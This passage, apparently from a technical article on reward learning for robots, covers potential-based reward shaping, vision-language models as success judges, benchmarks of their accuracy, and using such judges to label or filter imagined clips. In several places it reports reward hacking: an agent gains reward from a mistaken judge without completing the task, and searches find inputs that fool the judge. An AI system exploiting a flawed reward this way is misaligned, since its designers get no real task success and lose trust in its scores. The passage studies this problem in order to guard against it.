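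Another way to limit the damage is to use the learned reward only as a hint. In potential-based reward shaping, the agent has a true reward, here 1 for every step in which the object is in its goal position, and a function $\Phi$ estimates how close each state is to the goal. The program adds $\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the true reward at every step, where $\gamma$ is the discount. Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly everything cancels:

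$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent's actions can't change it. Wrong labels can then slow the agent's learning but can't change which policy is best. They also can't reward a pointless loop, because the hints around the loop cancel when $\gamma$ is 1 and add up to at most a small loss when $\gamma$ is slightly lower.

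In the experiments, shaping worked better than the true reward alone in all tasks, though only slightly where the labels were no better than chance. Adding the output of RL-VLM-F directly to the true reward interfered with learning on three tasks. In a separate door-opening test, the agent trained with shaping still learned when every label was wrong.

Image-based reward learning usually starts without a true reward, so shaping can't replace human labels. A team could add a potential $\Phi$, labelled by a vision-language model, to a reward network trained on people's answers. But the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged wouldn't cover model predictive control, because each plan stops after $H$ steps, where $\Phi$ isn't zero. This leaves the term $\gamma^H \Phi(s_H)$, so a mistaken $\Phi$ can change which plan is chosen.

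### Asking for the score directly

A vision-language model can also act as the reward model itself, with no smaller network in between. This saves a training step, but the agent then learns directly from any mistakes the model makes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, to judge at every step whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut over a peg. On recorded demonstrations, the model classified only 5.3 percent of unfinished attempts as successful. But an agent trained on its answers collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

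Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction:

1. Collect 3 to 10 successful demonstrations and mark the frames in which the task is complete.
2. Cut each demonstration of $T$ frames into $T$ clips, which all start at the beginning and end one frame later each time.
3. Ask the model whether each clip shows success, using the current instruction.
4. Give a second vision-language model the instruction, its error rates, a demonstration and five misjudged clips, and ask it for a better instruction.
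5. Keep the new instruction if it scores higher, and repeat from step 3 for 100 rounds.
6. Run the whole search ten times and use the best instruction.

During training, the model receives five frames from each finished episode and outputs 1 or 0 as the episode's only reward. The score in step 5 is the share of unfinished clips that the model classifies correctly, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it recognises, so one more percentage point of false successes lowers the score as much as missing every real success. On the task of putting a square nut on a peg, the model with the original instruction recognised 33 percent of the finished clips and wrongly accepted 1.4 percent of the unfinished ones. With the chosen instruction, it recognised only 6.7 percent of the finished clips but accepted no unfinished ones.

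Agents trained with the new instructions did better than those trained with the originals on this task and the others tested, so a rare reward can be enough if it is reliable. The researchers also trained a real robot on one task, placing a lid on a pot, in three training runs. The robot did about as well as it did with a hand-written test for success.

The perfect record on unfinished clips was measured on the same demonstrations used to choose the instruction. Those clips all come from successful attempts, so none shows a dropped object or a lid resting at an angle. Some instructions matched the model's visual errors. One called a blue stick red because the model classified it as red near the gripper. The researchers warn that an instruction may stop working if the visual conditions change.

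### How accurate these models are on robot video

Accuracy depends mostly on how visible success is in the images. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether models could tell success from failure in 2,197 robot attempts collected from 14 public sources. The metric was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The models came close to the maximum when an object visibly moved to its goal. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact, where a plug that touches a socket looks much the same as one that is fully inserted.

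Extra training on robot video helps mainly with familiar robots. In FailBench, models trained to detect failures did worse than the same models before that training. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent on new episodes from one robot model. On episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the chance that a success scored higher than a failure was 89 percent, compared with 90 percent before the extra training.

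*RoboReward* (2026) asks models to rate progress from 1 to 5. The model it trained had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.81 for GPT-5. But when Gumbsch and colleagues used the RoboReward model to train agents on four simulated tasks, the agents almost never succeeded. The simulated images may have been too different from the real robot videos the model was trained on. A reward model with a low average error can also be badly wrong in some cases, and an agent can find those cases during training.

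The exceptions can be blatant. In one example from RoboReward, a robot missed a drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5. It gave only 2 to an attempt in which the drawer opened.

Models also differ in whether they more often accept failures or reject successes. *VLAW* (2026) found that a small model's yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, so it accepted a "yes" only if the model gave it a probability above 0.8. *OSCAR* (2026) used GPT-5 to score imagined robot video and checked it on 100 real clips with human labels, where GPT-5 recognised 66 percent of the successes and rejected 90 percent of the failures.

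The share of false rewards rises as the robot succeeds less often, so a reward model is least reliable at the start of training, when real successes are rare. If the robot succeeds in half of 1,000 attempts, GPT-5 would correctly label 330 attempts as successes and wrongly label 50 as successes, so 13 percent of the rewards would be false. If the robot succeeds in only 100, GPT-5 would label 66 correctly and 90 wrongly as successes, and 58 percent of the rewards would be false.

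The camera's position also matters, because two images from a fixed camera may not show which state is closer to the goal. Gumbsch and colleagues always gave the model a view from outside the robot, even when the agent used a camera on the gripper.

### What cheap labels do to query synthesis

Searching for informative queries is worthwhile when each answer takes a long time to collect. In the driving study, ReQueST needed 194 seconds to produce one clip, and a person needed about 7 seconds per comparison. According to VLM-AR3L, the open model Phi-3.5-Vision compares two images in 0.38 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, it could label about 510 random pairs in the time ReQueST takes to produce one clip.

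Suppose the reward model assigns a 50 percent probability to each option in a pair being preferred. A label that is right 75 percent of the time then provides 0.19 bits, so 510 of them provide up to 97 bits. A person who is right 98 percent of the time provides 0.86 bits per label and could compare 27 pairs in 194 seconds, for a total of 23 bits. On these figures, random pairs with the less accurate labels are the better choice.

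The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent, but a model tends to repeat the same mistakes. If it wrongly labels every image of a gripper beside a closed drawer as a success, 10,000 more such labels will reinforce that error in the reward network. Beyond a certain point, adding labels makes the reward network match the labelling model more closely without bringing it closer to the user's standard.

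Labelling with a vision-language model also doesn't supply the images to label. RL-VLM-F, VLM-AR3L and the shaping study all sample pairs at random from the agent's past behaviour. The world model therefore remains useful for showing dangerous situations without putting the agent in them, even if searching for the clips with the most uncertain rewards becomes less important. A team could have a model compare thousands of ordinary imagined clips, and send people the pairs where two labelling models disagree or where swapping the order of the clips changes the answer.

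Vision-language models may also mislabel imagined frames. Labellers in the 3D arena were told to treat a half-transparent apple as absent, but a vision-language model might count it as an apple. A search that uses the model's score could also find images that fool it, just as it finds errors in a reward network. OSCAR's comparison with human labels used real clips, so it doesn't measure this problem. A simple test is to have the model label recordings before and after they pass through the world model's encoder and decoder, and count how often the label changes. This test covers blur and lost objects, but not impossible events.

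### Can a model judge realism?

If a model could recognise unrealistic clips, it could filter queries before anyone labels them. The best evidence on whether a model can do this comes from *WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its model compares two generated videos that start from the same image and should follow the same camera movements. It splits the videos into chunks of four actions and decides for each chunk which video follows the actions better and which looks better. It then combines these decisions by voting.

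To train it, the team had GPT-5.5 re-inspect the images and correct the labels for about 100,000 chunk comparisons originally labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 changed 42 percent of the annotations, in most cases only the written reasoning, and human reviewers accepted 87 percent of the changes they checked. The corrections mattered more than the original labels, since a model trained on Gemini's labels alone agreed with people about as often as Gemini did.

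For the test, three people judged each of 760 new pairs, with "tie" as a possible answer. The table shows how often each model matched the majority:

| Judge | Follows the actions | Appearance | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldReward | 78% | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 80% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, the base of WorldReward | 48% | 48% | 44% |

Training with WorldReward's scores also improved a world model. The video generator followed long combined camera movements 56 percent of the time, up from 20 percent before the training. People preferred its picture quality to that of a version trained with two separate rewards by 49 to 25 percent, and the rest were ties.

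So a model can partly automate the choice of more realistic clips. ReQueST could sample several versions of a query with the same starting frame and actions, and keep the one that wins the most WorldReward comparisons. This might reduce flicker and clips that ignore the steering. It wouldn't replace the realism weight, because the winner may still be unrealistic. For example, if the car passes through a wall without crashing in every version, WorldReward can only select the best-looking of those versions.

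The videos in this test also show a camera moving through a scene, so they don't test how well a model judges whether a cup would slip from a gripper or a tyre would lose its grip. The correct reward can depend on such events. Judgements of physical plausibility, like those in RENEW, would need a separate test with imagined clips and known outcomes.

### Where people's answers still matter

Most of these models haven't shown the accuracy that safety requires. In the driving study, the reward model failed when more than 15 percent of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong, and Gemini's error rates in VLM-AR3L ranged from 9 to 42 percent. Gemini was comparing pairs by progress towards a goal, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a team can't assume that a model is accurate enough on unsafe clips without testing it.

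People also know about limits that the instruction leaves out. For example, "Maximise drawer opening", one of the goals in VLM-AR3L, doesn't rule out pulling the drawer out onto the floor. A longer instruction can cover the cases its writer thinks of, but an imagined clip of the drawer falling can remind a person of a case they forgot. A model that applies the instruction literally may rate the same clip highly.

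Some preferences are also personal, such as how close to the edge of the road a car may drive. A vision-language model given the same instruction for every user would lead every user's car to drive the same way. Its answers are least reliable for users with uncommon preferences, and for robots, objects or kinds of contact missing from its training data.

Demo2Reward suggests a way to combine human and model labelling. A person could label a small set of imagined clips, including accidents and borderline cases, and the program could use these labels to tune the instruction. This would add the failed attempts that successful demonstrations lack, as well as the user's own standard. The person would also need to label a second set, not used for tuning, to check whether the model has learned the standard well enough to label the remaining clips.
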